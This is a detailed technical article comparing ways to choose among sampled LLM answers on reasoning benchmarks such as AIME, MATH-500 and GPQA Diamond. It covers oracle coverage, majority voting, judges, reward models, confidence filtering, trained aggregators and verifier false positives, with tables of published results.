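An oracle can also choose the size of the vote for each question. It uses the gold answer only to decide how many samples to draw, and the vote still picks the answer, so it is much weaker than oracle selection or oracle stopping. In the invented question from the first section, the gold answer, 19, has a probability of 0.25. Oracle selection from five samples succeeds with probability 0.76. Oracle stopping has the same success probability and draws about three samples on average. An oracle that only chooses the vote size can't do better than 0.25, the accuracy of a single sample, because larger votes favor the wrong answer, 84.

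*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured this kind of oracle on GPQA Diamond with two small models and seven vote sizes from 1 to 64.

| Model | One sample | Vote of 64 | Best vote size for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.342 | 0.369 | 0.486 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.273 | 0.313 | 0.440 |

The scores in the last column are too high because the same samples determine both the best vote size and its accuracy. The highest of seven noisy estimates is probably partly due to luck. When Bahuguna chose the size on one half of the samples and scored it on the other half, using votes of up to 32, the scores fell by 2.2 points for Qwen and 2.6 for Llama. Bahuguna estimates that the real gain over a single sample is 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama, rather than the 14 and 17 in the table.

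### How far the vote falls short

Brown and colleagues' 2024 results made the gap between coverage and practical selection widely known. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. They also tried majority voting and two methods that used a reward model, and the largest improvement among the three over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The model is old, but probability theory predicts this pattern, since the vote settles early while rare correct answers keep turning up.

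Bay and Yearick reanalyzed Brown and colleagues' GSM8K samples and examined the MATH-500 data described in the previous section. The table shows their results alongside Komiyama and colleagues' counts for AIME 2025.

| Benchmark and model | Samples per question | One sample | Vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10,000 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 256 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
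| AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B | 85 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Bay and Yearick call the difference between the last two columns the identifiability gap. In the infinite-sample limit, it is the share of questions on which the gold answer has some probability but is not the most probable answer. These questions are problems 14 and 30 for GPT-OSS-20B, and 43% of MATH-500 for the 1B model. The gap would be wider if all the wrong samples on each question agreed.

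Coverage is an upper bound only for rules that choose from the same N samples. At GPT-OSS-20B's observed rates, coverage at N = 3 is about 88%, below the 90% that a vote over unlimited samples would reach. Voting over many samples can therefore be more accurate than choosing perfectly among a few.

### Coverage from guessing

Coverage counts a correct final answer however the model reached it, so lucky guesses inflate it, especially on multiple-choice tests. Blind guessing among four options gives a coverage of 1 − (3/4)^5, or 76%, with five guesses and 99.99% with 32. On the AIME, where each answer is one of 1,000 integers, five blind guesses give only 0.5%, but 10,000 would almost certainly include the right answer.

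Oracle scores on multiple-choice tests look less impressive beside these figures. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-OSS-20B's coverage with five samples was 86%, ten points above blind guessing. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) reports results on 500 questions from MMLU, a four-option test covering many academic subjects. With 32 samples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the oracle scored 22.4 points higher than the vote. Blind guessing would produce an even larger gap, because 32 guesses almost always include the right letter, but a vote over them is right only about a quarter of the time.

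A model that repeats itself can have a much lower oracle accuracy than blind guessing. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026), a newer Qwen model gave the same letter all five times in 88% of its batches on GPQA Diamond. A perfect selector would have raised accuracy by only 3.0 points over taking the first sample, to about 51%. The gap can therefore be small because the model is consistently wrong, or large because its guesses vary.

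Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, found the same problem with numerical answers. One of their sets of probability problems had only 30 different answers in its test set, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached full coverage on it with 8,192 samples. They propose reporting Cover@τ, the share of questions on which at least a fraction τ of the samples are correct. If G(τ) denotes that share, coverage is a weighted average of it:

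$$\text{coverage}(N)=\int_0^1 N(1-\tau)^{N-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

At N = 1 the weights are equal, and the integral is single-sample accuracy. As N grows, the weight moves towards τ = 0, and the average threshold is 1/(N + 1). Coverage at N = 1,000 therefore depends mostly on whether the model succeeds about once in a thousand tries. GPT-OSS-20B's AIME 2025 counts give a Cover@τ of 90% at τ = 0.2, 83% at 0.5 and 60% at 0.8. Best-of-infinity doesn't correspond to any fixed threshold, because the share of samples the correct answer needs in order to win the vote depends on how the errors are distributed.

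However, correct answers that a model rarely gives can still come from sound reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 Llama-3-8B-Instruct solutions that reached the gold answer on GSM8K problems, and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them. Fifteen of these solutions were to problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time. Of those, 11 were sound, one was not, and three were to a problem whose gold answer was wrong. The 8B model sometimes gave that wrong answer, so coverage counted the problem as solved. The 70B model never gave it in 10,000 samples, and this was the only GSM8K problem it was marked as failing.

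Coverage also matters to researchers who train models, because reinforcement learning can only reward correct solutions that the model sometimes produces. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) treats coverage as a measure of reasoning potential for this reason. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses coverage, but stops at 32 samples because larger numbers reward repeated guessing. A moderate N is a sensible compromise when there are many possible answers, but with four options, even N = 5 gives too much credit for guessing.

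### When a checker can replace the gold answer

A real system can reach the oracle's accuracy if it can recognize a correct sample without the gold answer. Proof checkers such as Lean come closest, because they accept only valid proofs of the formal statement they are given, so a model can keep generating proofs until one passes. AIME answers are numbers, so using Lean would first require translating the question into a formal statement, and Lean can't check whether that translation is faithful.

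Most checkers are less reliable, and their false positives limit accuracy. Suppose 10% of a model's samples on a question are correct and always pass the check, while another 5% are wrong but also pass. The first sample to pass is then correct with probability 10/15, or two thirds. More sampling makes it more likely that something passes but doesn't change those odds, so coverage approaches 100% while accuracy approaches 67%.

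Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed the original tests of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, then checked them with much more extensive tests. Weaker models had more false positives. For some of them, the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could bring them up to GPT-4o's accuracy.

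Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct program a value of +1 and each false positive a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even assuming computation was free. The false positive rate rose with the number of attempts because the models solved the easy tasks early, leaving harder tasks on which a program that passed was more likely to be wrong.

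Tests can also reject correct programs. In CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 problems had supposedly correct solutions that failed the problem's own tests. In SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real software issues, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could give different results for the same program. Accepting a wrong sample ends the search with an error, but after rejecting a correct one, the search usually just needs more attempts, as long as the checker eventually accepts some correct solution.

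## Selection rules compared on the same five answers

The oracle requires the gold answer, so a real system needs another rule for choosing among its samples. It can count matching answers, ask a model to judge the solutions, or score each solution. Results from separate studies are hard to compare because the models, questions and samples differ. Komiyama and colleagues gave every rule the same five answers to each question, so a lucky or unlucky batch affects all the rules alike. They ran 16 trials and reported each rule's average accuracy with a two-sigma interval, which extends two standard errors either side of the average.

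### How each rule chooses

The majority vote needs only the final answers, while the other practical rules all use something about the solutions themselves.

They used the same model that wrote the answers as the judge. They gave it the problem and the last 5,000 characters of each solution's reasoning, because five complete solutions may not fit in the model's input. One version of the judge chooses among all five at once, and the other compares them in pairs until one is left. A judge working from excerpts can miss a mistake early in a long solution. In a preliminary test, having the model summarize its solutions first did not help.

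Another rule keeps the solution that a reward model scores highest. The comparison used one reward model with 70 billion parameters and two with 8 billion. In September 2025, the larger model ranked ninth on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, and the two smaller ones ranked first and sixth.

Self-certainty scores each solution by how far the model's next-token probabilities are from equal across the vocabulary, averaged over the whole solution, and keeps the solution with the highest score. A high score means one token was usually much more likely than the rest. The method needs no second model or extra text.

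### GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025

The last column shows how much of the gap between random selection and the oracle each rule closes. This is the rule's lead over random selection divided by the oracle's lead.

| Rule | Accuracy (%) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 91.04 ± 1.32 | 100% |
| Majority vote | 85.42 ± 2.01 | 62% |
| Judge, in pairs | 82.92 ± 2.57 | 45% |
| Judge, all at once | 81.25 ± 2.42 | 34% |
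| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 80.00 ± 2.51 | 25% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 79.79 ± 2.47 | 24% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 79.79 ± 2.54 | 24% |
| Random selection | 76.25 ± 2.71 | 0% |
| Self-certainty | 75.83 ± 2.47 | −3% |

The vote was the most accurate practical rule and needed the least compute. It beat the reward models by more than five points, which is more than sampling noise can explain. It led the pairwise judge by only 2.5 points, and their intervals overlap. The overlap doesn't settle the comparison, because the scores of rules that choose from the same answers tend to move together, so an interval for the difference between them would probably be narrower. The published tables don't include that interval.

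The vote does well here because the model's wrong answers to a problem rarely match. The published counts of correct samples on each problem let us calculate the accuracy of a vote of five under two extreme assumptions. It would be 78.8% if all the wrong samples on a problem gave the same answer, and 86.8% if no wrong answer appeared twice. The measured accuracy, 85.42%, is near the top of that range.

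Errors may become less scattered when models reason at length. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without a written chain of reasoning. On MATH-500, the model gave 339 distinct answers with reasoning and 522 without. Part of that drop must come from the model making fewer mistakes, which improves accuracy however the remaining errors are distributed.

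Five samples are also too few for the vote on some problems. At most a fifth of the model's samples are correct on problems 13, 14 and 30, which account for at least 2.6 points of the 5.6-point gap between the vote and the oracle. More samples would help on problem 13, where the correct answer is the most common one, but not on the other two.

### Other benchmarks and models

Komiyama and colleagues repeated the comparison on three more benchmarks and with two more models, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, but did not run every rule in every case.

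| Model and benchmark | Random | Vote | Oracle | Share closed by vote | Best other practical rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2025 | 76.25 | 85.42 | 91.04 | 62% | 82.92 (judge) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | 79.17 | 88.12 | 91.25 | 74% | 85.42 (judge, reward models) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MATH-500 | 93.91 | 95.31 | 95.56 | 85% | 94.31 (judge) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA Diamond | 67.65 | 70.07 | 85.98 | 13% | 70.22 (judge) |
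| Phi-4-reasoning, AIME 2025 | 63.96 | 76.67 | 85.00 | 60% | 72.92 (judge) |
| Phi-4-reasoning, AIME 2024 | 73.54 | 80.00 | 85.21 | 55% | 80.42 (judge) |
| Qwen3-30B, AIME 2025 | 86.04 | 88.75 | 92.71 | 41% | 89.38 (reward models) |
| Qwen3-30B, AIME 2024 | 90.00 | 92.92 | 93.54 | 82% | 92.71 (reward model) |

The selection rules score almost the same on MATH-500. The oracle is only 1.65 points above random selection, or about eight problems out of 500. On nearly all the others, the five samples are either all right or all wrong. When the samples are mixed, the correct answer is usually the most common, so majority voting gets most of those eight problems.

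The gap is much wider on GPQA Diamond, and the vote closes very little of it. With only four options, wrong answers that agree hurt the vote, and lucky guesses raise the oracle's score. A larger vote would not help much, since the estimated limit for GPT-OSS-20B is 72.2%, which would close only a quarter of the gap. Judges and reward models did no better on this benchmark, so the problem is not specific to voting. Much of the gap may be impossible to close without the gold answer, because a solution that reached the right letter by luck contains no sound argument to recognize.

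The 13% may also be too low because of a mistake in the published table. Random selection and self-certainty have the same entry for GPQA Diamond, 67.65 ± 1.38, and for Phi-4-reasoning on AIME 2024, 73.54 ± 2.31. The averages could easily match by chance on the AIME, where 16 trials of 30 problems give only 480 choices per rule, but two matches in both average and interval look more like a copying error. Random selection should also match single-sample accuracy, which the same paper reports as 64.2% for GPQA Diamond. If 64.2% is used as the random-selection score, the vote closes 27% of the gap. A copying error may not explain everything, because random selection on MATH-500 is also above single-sample accuracy, at 93.91 ± 0.40 against 92.8%, and that entry has no duplicate.

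Another rule beat the vote in three of the eight comparisons, by tiny amounts. With Qwen3-30B on AIME 2025, two reward models scored 89.38% against 88.75% for the vote, a difference of three choices out of 480. With Phi-4-reasoning on AIME 2024, the judge led by two choices out of 480. On GPQA Diamond, the pairwise judge led by 0.15 points. These results are practically ties, but they show that the vote's clear lead with GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025 does not hold for every model and test.

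The intervals in these tables account for the randomness of drawing five samples, but not for the choice of questions. If the 30 problems of AIME 2025 were a random sample from a larger pool of similar problems, GPT-OSS-20B's success rates on them would imply an interval of about ±11 points around its single-sample accuracy. Differences between rules are more stable because all the rules are tested on the same problems. Even so, the vote's 2.5-point lead over the pairwise judge amounts to less than one AIME problem, and another year's exam could reverse it.

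### Confidence as a weight or a filter

Self-certainty failed as a way to pick a single solution, but a confidence score can also adjust the vote. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, define the confidence of a token position from the k most likely tokens there:

$$C=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P(j)$$

The formula gives a high value when one token dominates, because the others then have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms. With k = 20, confidence is 3.0 if all 20 tokens are equally likely, and about 7.2 if one has a probability of 0.99 and the other 19 share the rest equally. Averaging confidence over a solution's tokens gives the solution a single score. A short breakdown can have little effect on the average of a long, confident solution, so Fu and colleagues also tried averaging over only the last 2,048 tokens, and over only the least confident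 tenth of the solution's overlapping stretches.

In a weighted vote, each solution adds its confidence to its answer's total instead of one vote. Weighting rarely changes the winner. If solutions with the correct answer are 10% more confident on average than solutions with the leading wrong answer, weighting can overturn a wrong result only when the wrong answer has less than 10% more votes.

The results fit this arithmetic. Fu and colleagues compared votes over 512 samples in 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark, and averaged 64 runs. Weighting votes by average confidence never changed accuracy by more than 0.4 points. The large gains came from filtering, which counts only the most confident tenth of the solutions. Filtering by confidence over the last 2,048 tokens raised GPT-OSS-120B from 97.0% to 99.9% on AIME 2025. It also raised DeepSeek-8B, a small model trained on the output of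 a larger one, from 69.6% to 83.9% on the February 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). It raised accuracy in 11 of the 14 pairings and lowered it in three, with an average gain of 2.3 points. The largest drop was from 92.9% to 88.9%, for GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT.

Filtering can do more than weighting because it changes the answer distribution. The most common answer among confident solutions may differ from the most common answer overall, so a filtered vote has its own infinite-sample limit, which can be higher or lower than the plain vote's. When the model is confidently wrong, the filter removes the correct solutions that would have outvoted the error. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to this overconfidence and suggest keeping 90% of the solutions as a safer setting, but that setting also gives up most of the gain.

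A broader test in 2026 was less favorable to weighting. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* evaluates seven confidence-weighted methods on eight models and five benchmarks, for 280 combinations. None was significantly better than the plain vote after a correction for the number of tests. Such a correction is strict and can hide improvements, but any hidden improvement must be small, because weighting almost never changed the answer and was right 56.3% of the time when it did.

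Confidence scores are more useful as vote weights than as a way to pick a winner. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) applies self-certainty in both ways to the same 256 solutions per question. Accuracy was 79.63% when solutions voted with weights based on their confidence rank, and 73.85% when the rule returned the most confident solution. One overconfident wrong solution can make the second rule fail, but it takes many to swing a vote. This helps explain why self-certainty did so badly on batches of five.

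A trained score may extract more from the same confidence values. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and Ran, 2026) trained a small network to predict whether a solution is correct from its sequence of confidence values alone. With 128 solutions per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, votes weighted by these predictions beat both the plain vote and fixed formulas such as confidence near the end of the solution. Unlike the plain vote, the network needs training on questions with known answers.

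Frequency can also serve as the filter. In *Best-of-Majority*, Di, Ji and colleagues discard answers that appear rarely and rank the rest by a reward model's scores. In their experiments on math problems, this beat both the plain vote and selection by reward alone. They let the system submit several answers and gave it credit for the best, so the result does not transfer directly to a single answer.

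### Training a model to combine solutions

A model can also read the sampled solutions and write a new one. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained Qwen3-1.7B to do this by reinforcement learning. They gave it a problem with eight attempted solutions, asked it to correct and combine them, and rewarded it when its final answer was right. Unlike the other rules, this aggregator can return an answer that none of the samples contained, so its accuracy can exceed coverage.

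The test used solutions from three sources: Qwen3-1.7B with its long reasoning mode off, the same model with that mode on, and the larger Qwen3-8B, also with that mode on. The AIME 2025 scores below are percentages.

| Rule, with eight solutions | 1.7B, reasoning off | 1.7B, reasoning on | 8B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sample accuracy | 10.00 | 35.68 | 69.27 |
| Majority vote | 15.42 | 45.89 | 78.70 |
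| Highest score from a 72B reward model | 18.62 | 40.35 | 69.57 |
| Aggregator without training | 17.79 | 44.85 | 76.73 |
| Trained aggregator | 19.77 | 50.00 | 79.70 |
| Coverage | 24.53 | 61.38 | 83.54 |

The trained aggregator was the best practical rule in all three columns, though its lead over the vote fell to one point with the strongest solutions. On the 2024 HMMT problems, it kept a large lead with the 8B model, 53.01% against 44.58%. Its gains were largest when the most common answer had few votes, and it did about as well as the vote when most solutions agreed.

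The choice of training examples mattered a good deal, because the aggregator has to learn both when to accept the majority and when to overrule it. Zhao and colleagues called a set of eight solutions hard if its most common answer was wrong. Training only on hard sets gave 46.06% on AIME 2025 with the 1.7B model's reasoning solutions, and adding every easy set gave 46.70%, both close to the plain vote. The 50.00% came from a mixture with half as many easy sets as hard ones.

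Zhao and colleagues' reward-model results agree with the best-of-five comparison wherever the solutions are strong. In the third column, choosing by reward was barely better than taking one sample. With the weakest solutions, though, the reward model beat the vote. If one sample in ten is correct, a batch of eight has a 57% chance of containing at least one correct answer but only a 19% chance of containing at least two, so the vote seldom has matching correct answers to count. A reward model needs only one correct solution in the batch. Zhao and colleagues also weighted votes by reward and got strangely poor results, in some cases below single-sample accuracy. The scale of the scores may be the cause, since negative weights would count against a frequent answer.

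### Passing votes between groups of samples

Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, tried to improve majority voting without training. They drew 128 samples per question from Qwen3-1.7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Their method assigns part of each group's vote to the group's most common letter, and that part is larger when the eight samples agree. It transfers the rest to groups with similar reasoning, as measured by a separate model that turns text into vectors. It then splits the transferred votes in the same way, and repeats this until all the votes are assigned to letters.

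They derived a condition for overturning a majority when two letters compete. Suppose k groups back letter A and m groups back letter B, with n groups in total and k larger than m. B wins if

$$n\,(r_A\lambda_A-r_B\lambda_B)>k-m$$

Here r is the ratio of the weight a camp's groups pass on to the weight they keep, and λ is the share of the passed weight that goes to the other camp. On one philosophy question, ten groups backed a wrong letter and six backed the right one. The left side was 5.43 and the right side was 4, so the six won. The ten had reached their letter by unrelated arguments and gave more than half of their spare weight to the other camp.

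Delegation raised accuracy over 12,032 questions from 40.71% with the vote to 42.21%. The condition for delegating doesn't depend on which letter is correct, so delegation can also replace a correct majority answer with a wrong one. On the 8,099 questions without a very large majority, it corrected 366 of the vote's errors and introduced 185 new ones.

The baseline, however, is weaker than an ordinary vote because it counts 16 group choices instead of 128 samples and treats every tie as an error. In one of the paper's examples, delegation correctly resolves an eight-to-eight tie that random tie-breaking would get right half the time. Part of the 1.5-point gain could therefore come from treating ties as errors. The paper's oracle, at 44.68%, also selects only from the 16 group choices, so it understates the coverage of the 128 samples.

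Sakai and colleagues also asked the model how likely its own answers were to be true. Correct answers received a higher estimate than wrong ones only 47% of the time, slightly below chance. Agreement within a group of eight answers separated right from wrong about 70% of the time. The model was small and sampled at a high temperature, but this is another case in which counting answers worked better than asking the model to judge them.

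### Costlier methods and newer judges

More elaborate inference methods have not reliably beaten the vote either. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared voting with self-scoring, repeated revision of a solution, and mixture-of-agents, in which models build on one another's drafts. Almost all of these methods were less accurate than voting for two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The alternatives occasionally beat voting with Llama-3.3-70B, which has no special training for reasoning. As in the reward-model results of Zhao and colleagues, the alternatives looked best when the original solutions were weaker. The revision methods took so much computation that the researchers ran them only once, so their curves are noisy.

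Self-scoring remains weak in more recent work. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), a model scoring its own candidates closed almost none of the gap to the oracle on competition mathematics. Comparing solutions in pairs seems to work better than scoring them separately. *$V_1$* (2026) reports that it gives higher accuracy for the same amount of computation, with 16 candidates per problem. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, so such methods have to limit how many they make. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses a knockout tournament, which needs only seven matches for eight candidates, and has several verifiers check different aspects of each pair. In its AIME example, only two of the eight solutions were correct, but both reached the final.

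A knockout can select a correct minority answer only if the judge is very reliable. A single correct solution among eight has to win three matches in a row. If the judge prefers it to a wrong one 80% of the time, it wins all three 51% of the time. At 95% reliability, that rises to 86%.

There is also less left to gain as models improve on these tests. With GPT-OSS-120B, a plain vote over 512 samples already scores 97.0% on AIME 2025, so even a perfect rule could add only about one problem. Judges matter more where voting can't be used at all, as in competitive programming, where two correct programs can look completely different. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) therefore trains a model to check its own solutions. It checks each candidate several times and ranks the candidates by the total of the verdicts, so the votes are on whether each program is correct rather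 than on what the answer is.

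## Large answer logs on the AIME

A vote of five covers only the start of the voting curve. To estimate the curve's limit, an evaluator needs enough answers to each question to identify the model's most common answer. Komiyama and colleagues released a log that large with their paper and based their infinite-sample scores on it.

### What the log contains

The log contains about 560,000 answers, or 4.2 billion tokens, from 11 open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Every model attempted both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and most also attempted MATH-500, GPQA Diamond or both. Each model answered each question it attempted at least 80 times. Komiyama and colleagues say technical reports usually use eight answers per question.

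All the models received the same prompt, except that one also had a recommended system message. The temperature was 0.8 for Phi-4-reasoning and 0.6 for the others. GPT-OSS-20B ran at medium reasoning effort, its default, and no model had tools. Some models could probably score higher with other settings.

Leaving unreadable answers out of the log raises single-sample accuracy, because each would otherwise count as wrong. It doesn't affect the vote if those answers would have been ignored there anyway. Gui and colleagues compared ignoring unreadable answers with counting them all as votes for the same wrong answer. The choice changed voted accuracy by at most 0.3 points on two science benchmarks, where such answers were rare, but by up to 49 points on an older collection in which 23% of the outputs were unreadable. AIME answers are plain integers, so the program should seldom misread a finished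 solution.

Other logs have as many attempts per question. For *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) collected 80 attempts per question from 20 reasoning models on four contests, including both of these AIME years. Their analysis scores each attempt only as right or wrong, which is enough to rank models by single-sample accuracy but not to compute a majority vote. The dataset *scorio math* has 80 attempts at each AIME 2026 question from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and from GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort.

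### Single-sample accuracy and the limit

The table lists the percentage scores that Komiyama and colleagues published for the two exams. The last two columns give the gain on AIME 2025, first in percentage points and then as a share of the model's single-sample error rate.

| Model | 2024, one sample | 2024, limit | 2025, one sample | 2025, limit | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
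| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 90.5 | 93.3 | 85.8 | 90.0 | 4.2 | 30% |
| AM-Thinking-v1 | 78.9 | 90.0 | 76.2 | 86.7 | 10.5 | 44% |
| MetaStone-S1-32B | 82.0 | 86.7 | 74.7 | 80.0 | 5.3 | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.0 | 90.0 | 74.4 | 90.0 | 15.6 | 61% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.0 | 86.7 | 74.4 | 80.0 | 5.6 | 22% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.5 | 80.0 | 65.5 | 73.3 | 7.8 | 23% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.9 | 86.7 | 64.3 | 83.3 | 19.0 | 53% |
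| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 71.5 | 86.7 | 62.7 | 76.7 | 14.0 | 38% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 71.6 | 86.7 | 60.0 | 73.3 | 13.3 | 33% |
| LIMO-v2 | 62.0 | 80.0 | 52.7 | 70.0 | 17.3 | 37% |
| Datarus-R1-14B-preview | 51.6 | 73.3 | 37.0 | 60.0 | 23.0 | 37% |

The limit is higher than single-sample accuracy for every model in both years. It could have been lower, as in the invented mixtures of easy and hard questions discussed earlier. The gain ranges from 4.2 points for Qwen3-30B to 23.0 for Datarus-R1-14B on AIME 2025, and from 2.8 to 21.7 for the same two models on AIME 2024.

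A limit score changes in steps of one question, or 3.3 points (half that for an exact tie). AM-Thinking-v1 is one question behind GPT-OSS-20B in the limit on AIME 2025. Single-sample accuracy is much smoother. GPT-OSS-20B's is 74.4%, with a sampling uncertainty of only about ±1.3 points given the success rates in the log.

The appendix by Komiyama and colleagues gives Phi-4-reasoning's limit score on AIME 2025 as 0.733 in the text but 0.833 in the tables, a difference of three questions. The tables are right. The question-by-question list shows the gold answer in first place on 25 of the 30 problems, and the researchers' slides from October 2025 give the same count. The figure in the text matches Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2's score, which may explain the error. It is still in the ICLR version.

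### Whether gains shrink as models improve

Models with lower single-sample accuracy tend to gain more percentage points from majority voting. The correlation between single-sample accuracy and the gain is −0.81 across the 11 models on AIME 2025 and −0.90 on AIME 2024. Some of this is unavoidable, since a model that is right 86% of the time can gain at most 14 points.

More accurate models have fewer errors for voting to remove, and measuring the share of errors removed adjusts for this. The correlation between this share and single-sample accuracy is −0.07 on AIME 2025 and −0.43 on AIME 2024, but with only 11 models, neither is distinguishable from zero. On AIME 2025, voting removes 30% of the strongest model's errors and 37% of the weakest model's.

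The gain from voting seems to depend more on the kind of model than on its starting accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and MetaStone-S1-32B start within 0.3 points of each other on AIME 2025, but GPT-OSS-20B gains almost three times as much as the other two. Phi-4-reasoning and Qwen3-4B also start close together but gain 19.0 and 7.8 points. The three Qwen3 models and MetaStone-S1-32B have the four smallest gains in both years. These models may tend to repeat an answer whether it is right or wrong, which would leave fewer scattered errors for the vote to remove. Phi-4-reasoning's higher temperature may also contribute to its gain by making its samples more varied.

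Smaller experiments on other tests suggest the same. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports majority votes over 16 samples for three sizes of Qwen2.5. On GSM8K, voting gained 10.8 points over a single sample for the 1.5B model, 4.6 for the 3B and 3.3 for the 7B. Those gains equal 36%, 29% and 33% of the single-sample error rate. On MATH-500, the 3B model gained the most. The gains there, in the same order, were 11.7, 13.6 and 6.5 points, or 21%, 31% and 20% of the error rate.

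When a model's accuracy is close to 100%, a gain of a point or two can remove a large share of its errors. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 answered 97.3% of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test correctly with its first sample, and 99.0% with a vote of five. The vote corrected 18 of about 28 errors and introduced none, though the paper calls such improvements negligible and says that the model usually repeats its wrong answer in all five samples. On a separate test of 77 questions, GPT-5 made only two mistakes, and the vote corrected neither.

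### AIME 2025 question by question

Komiyama and colleagues published the number of correct answers to each AIME 2025 problem among 85 samples from GPT-OSS-20B and 160 from Phi-4-reasoning. These counts show which problems account for the gains from majority voting. Each problem is worth 3.3 points. If a model is right on 70% of its samples for a problem and the vote is right in the limit, voting adds the remaining 30% of those points, or about 1 point. If the vote is wrong in the limit, the score falls by the points the model averaged on that problem with single samples.

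| How often the model is right | GPT-OSS-20B: questions | Points gained | Phi-4-reasoning: questions | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 13 | +1.2 | 9 | +1.2 |
| 40% to 90% | 13 | +12.4 | 14 | +14.6 |
| Under 40%, vote right | 1 | +2.7 | 2 | +4.5 |
| Under 40%, vote wrong | 3 | −0.7 | 5 | −1.2 |
| Whole exam | 30 | +15.6 | 30 | +19.1 |

About four fifths of GPT-OSS-20B's gain, and three quarters of Phi-4-reasoning's, comes from questions that the model solves 40% to 90% of the time. The majority vote is correct on all of these questions. On Problem 7, a typical example, GPT-OSS-20B was right in 52 of 85 samples and Phi-4-reasoning in 96 of 160, or about 60% each, and the vote is reliably correct. Voting can add little on questions that a model already solves almost every time.

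The losses are small because the models were rarely right on the questions that the vote gets wrong. For GPT-OSS-20B, voting discards 17 correct samples on the three problems it gets wrong and overrules 414 wrong samples on the 27 it gets right.

On 20 of the 30 problems, both models are right more than half the time, so if those rates are accurate, majority voting gives the correct answer in the limit of infinite samples.

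| Problem | Gold answer | GPT-OSS-20B: samples right | Most common answer | Phi-4-reasoning: samples right | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81 | 62% | 81 | 36% | 81 |
| 13 | 204 | 20% | 204 | 3% | 487/3 |
| 14 | 60 | 4% | 74 | 3% | 63 |
| 15 | 735 | 0% | 147 | 0% | 147 |
| 22 | 237 | 100% | 237 | 28% | 60671 |
| 23 | 610 | 53% | 610 | 41% | 610 |
| 24 | 149 | 68% | 149 | 48% | 149 |
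| 28 | 248 | 42% | 248 | 1% | 625 |
| 29 | 104 | 84% | 104 | 47% | 104 |
| 30 | 240 | 16% | 188 | 30% | 240 |

Majority voting gets two problems right for GPT-OSS-20B even though fewer than half of its samples are correct. On problem 13, the 17 correct samples win because the 68 wrong ones are split among at least four different answers. On problem 28, 36 samples are correct. Phi-4-reasoning has five such problems. If the correct answer needed more than half of the samples, Phi-4-reasoning's limit would drop from 83.3% to 66.7%, and GPT-OSS-20B's from 90.0% to 83.3%.

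In other logs, too, correct answers often win without getting more than half the votes. Gui and colleagues calculated the results of nine-answer votes for 104 model-test pairs, most of them involving mathematics contests. The median score was 5.8 points higher than it would have been if a correct answer had needed more than half the votes.

### Shared mistakes

On problem 13, GPT-OSS-20B's correct answer wins the vote with 20% of the samples. Phi-4-reasoning's correct answer to problem 22 loses with 28%, or 45 samples, because one wrong answer, 60671, appeared more often.

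That number apparently comes from a small counting mistake. The problem asks for the probability that a random subset of the 15 divisors of 2025 is nonempty and has 2025 as its least common multiple. Contestants write this as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and answer with m + n. Of the 32,768 subsets, 27,904 qualify, so the probability is 109/128 and the answer is 237. Leaving the empty set out of the total gives 27,904/32,767, and so an answer of 60,671. The model apparently did the hard part correctly but often made this same mistake, which more samples would only repeat.

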